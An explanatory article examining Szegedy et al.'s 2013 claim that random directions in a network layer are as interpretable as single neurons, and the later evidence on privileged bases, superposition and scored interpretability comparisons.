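# Szegedy et al.'s claim that random directions are as interpretable as single neurons

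## The 2013 claim and the images behind it

An artificial neural network processes an input through layers of units called neurons. For a given input, such as a photograph, each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. Training, rather than a person, determines what each neuron responds to, so researchers must work out afterwards what a network has learned. They often began by studying neurons one at a time, assuming that each represented something a person could recognise and name.

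In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues disputed that assumption. They reported that a random mix of a layer's neurons is as easy to interpret as any one neuron, and offered sixteen rows of pictures as evidence. They concluded that the meaning a network extracts from images lies in the layer's activity as a whole. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014 and is known mostly for its second finding, adversarial examples, which are images that the network misclassifies after changes so slight that a person hardly sees them.

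### Neurons and directions

Suppose a layer has only three neurons. Each image then produces three activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. In AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Szegedy and colleagues examined, the two layers just before the output have 4,096 neurons each, so each layer maps an image to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

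A direction in this space is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and an image's score along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. Along the direction with weights (1, 0, 0), the score is the activation of the first neuron. The directions that each pick out one neuron in this way make up the neuron basis, which Szegedy and colleagues call the natural basis. Other directions mix several neurons. The table gives invented activations for four images, with their scores along a direction whose weights are 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3.

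| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score along the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |

Ranking the images by the last column puts image C first, although it comes first on none of the three neurons. The inputs that score highest on a neuron or a direction are its top-activating examples. A researcher chooses the weights of a random direction by chance, without regard to what the network learned. Since the direction adds together the activations of neurons that may be unrelated, one might expect its top-activating examples to have little in common.

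### Naming a neuron after its images

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, explained the reasoning behind the practice that the 2013 paper questioned. They reasoned that the pattern a neuron responds to most strongly could be a good first approximation of what the neuron does, and that the simplest way to find such a pattern is to search a dataset for the inputs with the highest activation. But they noted that someone then has to decide how many inputs to keep and what those inputs have in common, and that perhaps only part of each input drives the activation. They instead constructed an input from scratch, adjusting its pixels step by step until the activation stopped rising.

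Others kept using dataset images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and found a neuron that responds to faces. They displayed the 48 test images that activated it most, and warned that such a display may fit noise. But they also found that the neuron's activation alone separated faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The work was inspired by neuroscience and by the conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond only to one very specific kind of thing.

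Two papers from November 2013 show how settled the habit had become. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) ran about 10 million image regions through their version of AlexNet, sorted the regions by the activation of one neuron and looked at the top 16. They described neurons for sheep, diagonal bars and red blobs, among others. In a later revision they also showed a neuron that fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of what researchers now call a polysemantic neuron. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at the top nine activations of each feature map (a group of neurons that apply one filter at different places in the image) and found dog faces, birds' legs and keyboards. The nine image patches for one feature map appeared to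 have little in common, but a reconstruction of the pattern behind the activations indicated that the map was responding to grass in the background. As *Feature Visualization* explains, top-activating examples do not separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause.

Two of the 2013 paper's seven authors, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had helped develop the practice it criticized. The seven objected that anyone who inspects single neurons assumes that the neurons form a "distinguished basis", a set of axes better suited than others to extracting meaning. Looking along other axes tests this assumption.

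### The experiment

Write φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in some layer, and I for a set of images that the network did not see in training. The usual practice selects the images x′ for which

x′ = argmax over x ∈ I of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here eᵢ is the direction with weight 1 on neuron i and 0 on all others, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the weighted sum described above. Argmax means the image that makes this sum largest. Szegedy and colleagues also admit images that come close to the maximum, which is how they obtain a row of pictures for each neuron. Their experiment then changes a single symbol:

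x′ = argmax over x ∈ I of ⟨φ(x), v⟩

where v is a random direction. In practice this means running every held-out image through the network, recording φ(x), taking its inner product with eᵢ or with v, and sorting the images by the result. The last step is to look at the images at the top of the list and judge by eye whether they belong together.

They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test set as I. They then repeated it with AlexNet, using the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network they printed four rows of images for single neurons and four for random directions, and captioned each row with what the neuron or direction was sensitive to.

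| Network | Single neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| MNIST | upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | lower left loop |
| MNIST | left, upper round stroke | round top stroke |
| MNIST | diagonal straight stroke | right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers | white, spread flowers |
| AlexNet | postures | white dogs |
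| AlexNet | round, spiky flowers | spread shapes |
| AlexNet | round green or yellow objects | dogs with brown heads |

Apart from the images, these labels are the only reported result. They partly support the claim, because a reader given the sixteen labels in shuffled order would struggle to sort them back into two columns. On MNIST, each column has one label with an "or" between two kinds of stroke, and on AlexNet, "postures" is about as loose as "spread shapes". But the labels also show how much latitude the labeller had. By a rough count, more than half of the ten digits contain either an upper straight stroke or a lower round one, so that description would fit many rows of digits chosen at random.

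### Three claims in one

Szegedy and colleagues move quickly from the pictures to their conclusion, and on the way they make three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that random directions look coherent, meaning that the top-ranked images for a direction share something a person can name. Szegedy et al. write that any random direction will do, and they support this with eight rows of images. They also claim that neurons look no more coherent than random directions, so the neuron basis is "not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer. And they infer that the space of activations, rather than the individual neurons, carries the meaning. They write in the abstract that the results suggest this, and in the introduction that it "seems" to hold for the bulk of the semantic information.

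Random directions could look coherent while neurons look even more coherent. Judging eight rows of each by eye could reveal a large difference but is unlikely to reveal a smaller one. Even a perfect tie would not establish that the space carries the meaning, because a method that finds a plausible row of images for any direction cannot show where meaning lies. Meaning could also lie in the space without a tie, since the meaningful directions might be neither single neurons nor random mixes. The later superposition hypothesis is one example, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes as a network encoding more features than it has orthogonal directions.

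Many researchers conjectured that networks "disentangle" the factors that make images differ, so that one neuron comes to track colour, for example, and another pose. Szegedy and colleagues also argued that this conjecture is in doubt if neurons are no easier to interpret than random mixes of neurons.

### The comparison with word vectors

Szegedy et al. supported the idea that meaning belongs to the space by citing a result about language. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple models to represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and found that differences between vectors capture relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". They tested this on 8,869 questions about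 meaning and 10,675 about grammar, and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. Their best model got 65.6% right.

Szegedy and colleagues called this conclusion similar to their own but even stronger, and added an argument about coordinates that Mikolov and colleagues had not made. They observed that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation, which turns the whole cloud of vectors around the origin without changing any lengths or angles. The analogy test uses only sums of vectors and the angles between them, so a rotation changes the individual coordinates but not the test's answers. If nothing distinguishes one set of axes from another, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

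It is doubtful how far this carries over to image networks. The directions in the analogy test are not random, because they come from chosen pairs of words. The word models also have no nonlinear hidden layer, whereas AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special (in later terminology, they form a privileged basis). The methods differ too. Mikolov and colleagues noted that earlier papers had printed tables of example words and judged them intuitively, and they built their test set to be more demanding. The rows of flowers and dogs, like those tables, are examples judged intuitively.

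### What the paper leaves out

Szegedy and colleagues report no score for how coherent a row of images is, and they used no independent raters. In the abstract they cite "various methods of unit analysis", but the section on neurons describes only one, which is to rank images and look at the top ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later compared single neurons and random directions by measurement. It treats the 2013 claim as the default assumption and finds evidence against it.

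The authors also omit several details that a replication would need. They do not name the layer, describing it as "high level units" in the abstract and "the last feature layer" in the introduction. The MNIST network is unclear too, since they call it convolutional but list only a fully connected network and an autoencoder-based classifier among their MNIST architectures. Nor do they explain how they drew v, which affects what the experiment compares. If the weights spread evenly over thousands of neurons, no single neuron counts for much. A draw that left most weights near zero would produce directions close to single neurons, so the test would nearly be comparing neurons with neurons.

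Szegedy et al. state under one set of their adversarial images that they picked the examples strictly at random, with no selection afterwards. They make no such statement under the sixteen rows of images for neurons and random directions, and they do not mention how many rows they looked at before printing these.

Szegedy et al. acknowledged that looking at top images gives insight into a particular subset of the inputs and does not explain what happens on the rest. A row of pictures shows a tiny part of a ranking of thousands of images. A neuron and a random direction could have similar images at the top of their rankings but behave quite differently in the middle, where most images fall.

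The most serious gap is the lack of any baseline. Szegedy et al. did not repeat the exercise on an untrained network, which would have indicated how much of the coherence comes from learning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised an even simpler comparison in slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He wondered how much meaning people would read into an equally large random collection of training images. People are very good at finding themes in random material, and he cited work by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson in which they found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. Shalizi had some sympathy with the paper's conclusion, and wrote that there is no "white flower" cell in the network just as there are no grandmother cells in the brain. But he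 thought the problem weakened the case for interpreting single neurons as well as random directions, since both relied on people looking for themes in sets of images. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience, suggested that the images for single neurons might still be more "prototypical" than those for random directions.

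## Why random directions can look meaningful, and what sets neuron axes apart

Shalizi suspected that people would find a theme in almost any row of pictures. But the pictures can also be truly alike for a reason that has little to do with the direction that selected them. A trained classifier tends to give images of the same class similar activations, so its activation space contains clusters, and some cluster will lie furthest along any given direction.

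### Coherent rows from clusters

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons and the test set contains 10 classes of 1,000 images each. The class mean is the average of the activation vectors for a class's images. Suppose also that the ten class means are at right angles to one another, each at distance 10 from the origin, and that the images of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.2 in any direction.

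A random direction of length 1 typically has a cosine of about 1/√256, or 1/16, with any one class mean, so the scores of the ten class means have a standard deviation of 10/16 = 0.625. The highest of the ten exceeds the second highest by about 0.34 on average. At that gap, the eighth-best image of the leading class scores about 0.49 above the leading class's mean, while the best image of the runner-up class typically scores only 0.31 above that mean. The top eight images therefore all come from one class, and what they share is easy to name.

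Yet the direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with that class's mean (an angle of roughly 84 degrees). It also detects the class poorly, since an image from the runner-up class outscores one from the leading class about one time in nine. A direction pointing straight at the class mean would separate the class from all the others by fifty standard deviations, but its top eight images would look no more uniform than this direction's.

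The gap varies between random directions. By a rough calculation, two in three directions give a row of images from a single class. For about one in eight, the gap is below 0.05, and around three or four of the top eight images come from the runner-up class. Such a row needs a label with an "or", like two of the MNIST labels in the 2013 paper.

The example does not depend on the neuron axes. If the clusters lie at arbitrary angles to those axes, a single neuron is just another arbitrary direction and produces rows of the same quality, which matches what Szegedy and colleagues reported. Real layers are messier, since AlexNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes and related classes probably lie close together. But the example shows that random directions can look coherent without having any special role in the network.

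### Why the activation function singles out neurons

There is a good argument that no set of axes should matter. Suppose a layer has activations h, and the next layer has weights W and computes Wh. For any rotation R, replacing h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged, since WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The rotation loses no information because the next layer's weights can undo it.

The word vectors in the previous section are an example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the argument holds for these vectors with any invertible matrix in place of R, and say that such a representation has no privileged basis.

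A hidden layer of AlexNet also applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. If a layer has two neurons with values (1, −1) before this step, rotating by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71). Because the order matters, the next layer's weights generally can't undo a rotation made before the ReLU. This makes the neuron axes a privileged basis.

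Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of axes survive. They looked for invertible matrices A such that, for some invertible matrix B,

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

where σ is the activation function. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, the only ones that do are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A similar restriction holds for GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

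Godfrey and colleagues also checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did.

A network can therefore benefit from aligning features with neurons, because ReLU can then cut off weak or negative evidence for one feature without affecting others. If a feature is spread over fifty neurons, ReLU instead cuts off fifty different mixtures of features at zero.

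This incentive is not a guarantee, because the next layer can use a weighted sum of neurons as easily as a single neuron. Training can also avoid the ReLU's effect. When Elhage and colleagues gave a small network's hidden neurons biases (constants added before the ReLU), training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where ReLU changes nothing.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that two ReLU networks must share certain neuron axes if their activations match at two successive layers, up to a linear map and a shift. Each neuron in one network must match a neuron in the other, apart from a rescaling, if it takes both positive and negative values before the ReLU and the next layer depends on its output. This is because ReLU creates a kink where a neuron crosses zero, and no linear map can remove a kink. But two networks could share an axis without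 a person being able to name what it represents.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried to explain which neurons should be easiest to name. Before the ReLU, each of K neurons is either positive or negative, which divides the space into 2ᴷ regions. ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged and collapses the all-negative one to a point. With three neurons, it flattens three of the other regions onto planes and three onto lines. Each neuron is active in half of all the regions (the appendix mistakenly gives the count as K!), but images on a line differ only in the activation of one neuron.

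Klindt and colleagues inferred that neurons that are often active alone should be more interpretable. In support, they found that neurons whose activity tracked the rest of the layer scored lower on their measure of interpretability. This evidence is a correlation, and the argument for the inference is informal. A neuron could often be active alone and still be hard to interpret if it were the only one to represent a group of images with nothing obvious in common.

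### Moving the preferred axes

In an ordinary network the activation function acts along the neuron axes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the activation function from that of the neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) separated them using small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. Bird applied the activation function tanh along chosen directions, most of which did not coincide with neurons.

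Bird left out normalization and regularization, which might themselves favour particular axes. The layer studied also had no activation function directly before it, so tanh could not create a pattern in its activations just by squashing them.

To see how the activations were distributed, Bird swept a cone through the planes between pairs of directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. After training, but not before, the share rose and fell in step with the tanh directions. In a network with ten neurons, sweeps based on the neuron axes or on random axes showed no such pattern, apart from one small peak for the neuron axes. In some variants the activations lay away from the tanh directions instead of clustering along them, but their arrangement still depended on the activation function.

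The experiment is good evidence that neuron axes are special because designers apply the activation function along them. It is weaker evidence that single axes stand for concepts. Bird cautioned that alignment across a whole dataset only suggests this, and the examples of axes for sky or vehicles were hand-picked.

Besides activation functions, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalizers, initializers and optimizers as possible causes of what sets axes apart. These other causes matter for the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer language model adds its output. Like word embeddings, the residual stream has no activation function on each coordinate, so in theory its axes should be arbitrary.

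Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that the axes of a transformer's residual stream differ in practice from random directions. They provisionally blamed Adam, a common training algorithm that scales updates separately for each dimension. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* gives a thought experiment to show why Adam has this effect. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is reversed afterward, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

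The effect seems to be consistent but small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched coordinates between one small language model and twelve others. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the correlation was higher on the models' own axes in all twelve pairs.

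### Superposition

If activation functions encourage features to line up with neurons, it is unclear why some neurons are polysemantic, such as the one that fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots. The superposition hypothesis attributes this to the network having more features to represent than neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A layer could therefore represent more features than it has neurons, but the features would interfere with one another, so that one active feature makes others look slightly active.

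Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do learn to store features in this way. Because nobody has a list of the true features of photographs or text, they generated artificial inputs in which each entry of x is a feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into a shorter list h and then reconstructs them:

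h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, sparsity determined how many features the network kept and how it arranged them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

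The pentagon needs sparse features, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the five directions have length 1, with neighbours 72 degrees apart, and only one feature is active, with value 1. The inner products with the active direction give outputs of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets all four to zero and reduces the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors could make up for this loss.

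But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each has an output of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The inactive feature between them has an output of 0.31, so it appears to be present. Such errors are tolerable only if features rarely occur together. Without the ReLU, the network cannot filter out interference, and Elhage and colleagues found that storing more features than it has dimensions never improves its performance.

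The list h in this network has no activation function, so its axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to h and trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had a separate neuron, and three others shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic.

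So the hypothesis predicts that clean and polysemantic neurons can exist side by side, with more mixing when features are rarer. It also predicts that top-activating examples will make some neurons look cleaner than they are. In a larger toy network trained to compute absolute values, many neurons combined one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature. The mixture shows only at lower activations, which the rows of images in the 2013 paper leave out.

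Suppose 10,000 features point in random directions in a 256-dimensional space. A new random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.24 with the closest feature, so it is a mixture of many features, each contributing weakly. The images that activate it most may still look alike, as they did in the cluster example, but the feature directions should be easier to interpret than either random directions or polysemantic neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to look for them.

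### Rotated features and surplus features

Superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, list two others. Noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, may spread one feature over several neurons. The features may also lie at right angles to one another but not along the neuron axes.

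In a layer of two neurons with features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. If the layer instead has three features, 120 degrees apart, no rotation can give each its own axis, because there are only two axes. A full description then needs more directions than there are neurons.

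The 2013 experiment could not distinguish between features on rotated axes, features in superposition, and features aligned with neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, a feature would have a typical cosine of 1/16 with any neuron or random direction, whether the layer had 256 features on randomly rotated axes or 10,000 in superposition. Neurons and random directions would then be similar mixtures of features, and their top images would look about equally coherent. Even features that lined up exactly with neurons might have gone unnoticed, because a neuron aligned with a class and a random direction can both have eight top images from that class.

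Drawing more random directions would not help either, because a random rotation has practically no chance of landing on the right axes. De Varda and colleagues instead searched for them in the residual stream, adjusting a rotation until its axes matched a set of linguistic features as closely as possible. The best rotation did far better on new examples than the models' own axes, and a single rotation worked about equally well for all 16 linguistic tests. This suggests much of the structure lies off the neuron axes. But 16 tests involve far fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions, so a rotation could fit them all even if the models also store thousands of other features in superposition.

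## Scored comparisons in image networks

When a layer's images form clusters, the top few images look coherent for both neurons and random directions, so a fair comparison needs a stricter measure than inspecting those images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed such a measure to test two hypotheses. The first is that people find interpretable neurons because most directions in activation space are interpretable, and for this they quote Szegedy et al.'s finding of "no distinction" between neurons and random combinations of them. Rotating the axes should then change which concepts the axes match but not how many. The second is that interpretable directions are rare and training aligns them with neurons, in which case rotation should reduce the number of matches.

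### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Bau and colleagues scored the feature maps of convolutional layers, treating all the neurons that share a filter as one unit. They compared each unit's activation map, the grid of its activations for a photograph, with regions that people had labelled. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

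To score unit k on concept c, they first find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. Enlarging the activation map to the size of the image x and keeping the part above the threshold gives a mask, M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region labelled with the concept, the score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

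Both sums run over the images with labels of the same type as c, such as object labels. The score is 1 if the mask and the labelled region always coincide, and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it matches best if its score for that concept is above 0.04. The measure for a layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of concepts with at least one detector.

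A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If lamps and the mask each cover 0.5% of all pixels, the unit reaches 0.04 when about 7.7% of its mask falls on lamps. That is about fifteen times the 0.5% expected from a randomly placed mask, but more than nine-tenths of the unit's mask still lies on something else.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels on units that people had already found interpretable. For each unit, online raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The score is therefore most trustworthy in conv5, where Bau and colleagues compared neurons with random directions.

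### Rotating the axes

The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Its conv5 layer has 256 units. Bau and colleagues drew a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q and replaced the layer's activations f(x) with Qf(x), so that each new axis was a random direction at right angles to all the others. They then scored the new axes the same way they had scored the units.

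The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes partway, using fractional powers Q^α of the rotation Q, and the number of detectors fell as α rose from 0 to 1.

The rotation removed no information, because the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer paper by the same group, confirmed this by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated activations. Its accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. (Godfrey and colleagues found that a rotation reduced accuracy because they applied it before the ReLU, not after.) The longer paper also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a scene collection with 365 categories. The number of detectors dropped in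 both. The ImageNet result is the most relevant to Szegedy and colleagues' claim, since they also used an AlexNet and ImageNet photographs.

This is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are no better than a random basis, at least in conv5. However, about a fifth of the unique detectors remained after the rotation, so some random directions still match a concept well enough to count as detectors.

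The score also ignores any concept that Broden does not label. Random directions and neurons could both track unlabelled concepts that people would recognise. This gap would explain the drop only if random directions tracked such concepts more often than neurons do, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

The 80% figure is a fall in the number of unique detectors. Ten directions that all match "sky" count as one, so the share of axes that match some concept may have fallen by more or less than 80%. The count also depends on a threshold, so a modest drop in every score could push many axes below it at once. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

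The choice of layer may matter more. Szegedy and colleagues probably looked at one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, judging by their description. Those layers have no activation maps to compare with labelled regions, so the rotation test provides no direct evidence about them.

### Tidy top images, poor matches

Both papers' observations can be right, because they concern different parts of the ranking. Szegedy et al. looked at a handful of images per direction. The scored comparison covers more than 59,000 images, and its 0.5% cutoff admits, on average, nearly one of the 13 × 13 positions in each image's conv5 activation map. Intersection over union also penalises a direction for every labelled region it misses, and the top images do not show these misses.

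In the invented layer with ten classes of 1,000 images, a random direction and a direction pointing at a class mean could each have eight top images from a single class. If the comparison instead covers the top 1,000 images, as many as the class contains, the direction pointing at the class mean picks out exactly that class, for an intersection over union of 1. With average gaps between the classes, the random direction picks out about 790 of the class's 1,000 images, for a score of about 0.65.

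In the longer Network Dissection paper, the best head detector among the rotated axes has top-activating images that look highly consistent, but it matches heads less well over the whole dataset than the best single unit does.

In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert considered both papers and found their experience broadly consistent with each. In GoogLeNet, another classifier trained on ImageNet, they found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, since they gave no rates and displayed random directions they had chosen for being interpretable. One of their example neurons responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies, and they concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

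### Alignment as a product of training

If concepts line up with neurons because of learning, the detectors should appear during training. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Networks trained from different random starting points ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

The longer paper links this to *Convergent learning* (2015), in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately initialized networks and found that many units converge to the same representations. If no axes were special, training could give each network a different arbitrary rotation of the representation, and there would be little reason for single units to match.

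Networks align to different degrees. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of unique detectors but left accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspected that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training, but they did not test this explanation.

They also widened conv5 from 256 units to 768 and removed the fully connected layers above it. The wider layer had detectors for many more concepts, although the network's accuracy was half a point lower. Superposition would predict this increase if concepts had been sharing neurons for lack of room. But widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected, so either the network had run out of useful concepts to separate or the extra ones were not in Broden.

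### Directions chosen to beat neurons

Later studies mostly asked whether some other set of directions is easier to interpret than neurons. Finding such a set would support the idea that meaning lies in the space, but not the claim that random directions are as interpretable as neurons. Suppose each of a layer's features lies 20 degrees from one of its neurons. Directions fitted to the features would be easier to interpret than the neurons, but the neurons, with a cosine of 0.94 to the features, would still be far easier to interpret than random directions.

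Such searches have a precedent in word vectors, whose original axes are arbitrary. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts how Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of choosing the axes. One was singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing data, and the other required every word to have only a few non-zero coordinates, none of them negative. Both sets of vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. But on a test of whether people could interpret the axes, the sparse vectors scored 92%, compared with 46% for those from singular value decomposition.

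Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the largest test with people for image networks, reported in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised for publication in 2026). They recruited 481 participants online and tested 80 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that do not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other participants did the same task with a learned direction in place of each neuron.

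To find that direction, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activate the neuron and recorded the whole layer's activations for them. They then extracted ten directions using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of a few directions with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, for example, this procedure can separate the two.

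Some trials in the first experiment were too easy. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, a participant could succeed by noticing that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys. The later experiments therefore used contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
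| ResNet50 | matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions scored higher than neurons in every comparison, and in ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled without the easy trials. But neurons scored far above chance throughout, and none of the comparisons included random directions.

Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated the learned directions are, on a scale from 0 (weights spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. A direction with normally distributed random weights would score about 0.2, so the learned directions rely on relatively few neurons, but more than one.

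Klindt and colleagues scored interpretability with a formula instead of human participants. Their index is the average similarity between the top five images for a direction, measured with a separate image network. They applied it to 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, because the index agreed best with human judgements in early layers. To find alternative directions, they used the K-means algorithm to sort the layer's activation vectors into 256 clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons on average, and higher than those of a sparse autoencoder.

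The index favours clusters because images near the centre of a cluster resemble one another across the whole layer, whereas the top images for a neuron need only share a high value on one coordinate. A further test, in which a program predicted which of two images activates a direction more, partly addresses this problem. Cluster directions still scored higher than neurons, even on images from the middle of the ranking.

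Klindt and colleagues also repeated the analysis on an untrained network, a control that Szegedy et al. had left out. The cluster directions already scored higher than the neurons there, so learning alone cannot explain the gap. Colour was the best predictor of activations before training, but training made category labels much better predictors than they had been.

The closest they came to the 2013 comparison was adding pairs of neurons. Most sums scored worse than the better neuron of the pair, but this does not by itself show that mixing neurons harms interpretability. Even if sums and single neurons had the same distribution of scores and the scores were independent, a sum would score worse than the better of two neurons two times in three.

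The same pattern appears in recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain. Earlier researchers had reported that single neurons in these recordings encode separate, interpretable features. Klindt and colleagues found that cluster directions in the same data were even more interpretable.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, studied AlexNet, including its fully connected layers. They compared neurons with principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, chosen in turn so that each captures as much of the remaining variation in the activations as possible. They displayed images from one end of a direction to the other, rather than only the top images. The 22 participants saw each display twice, once in order and once shuffled, and had to pick the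 ordered one. On average they did better with principal components in every layer, by an especially large margin in one early convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers before the output. Szegedy and colleagues most likely worked in those two fully connected layers.

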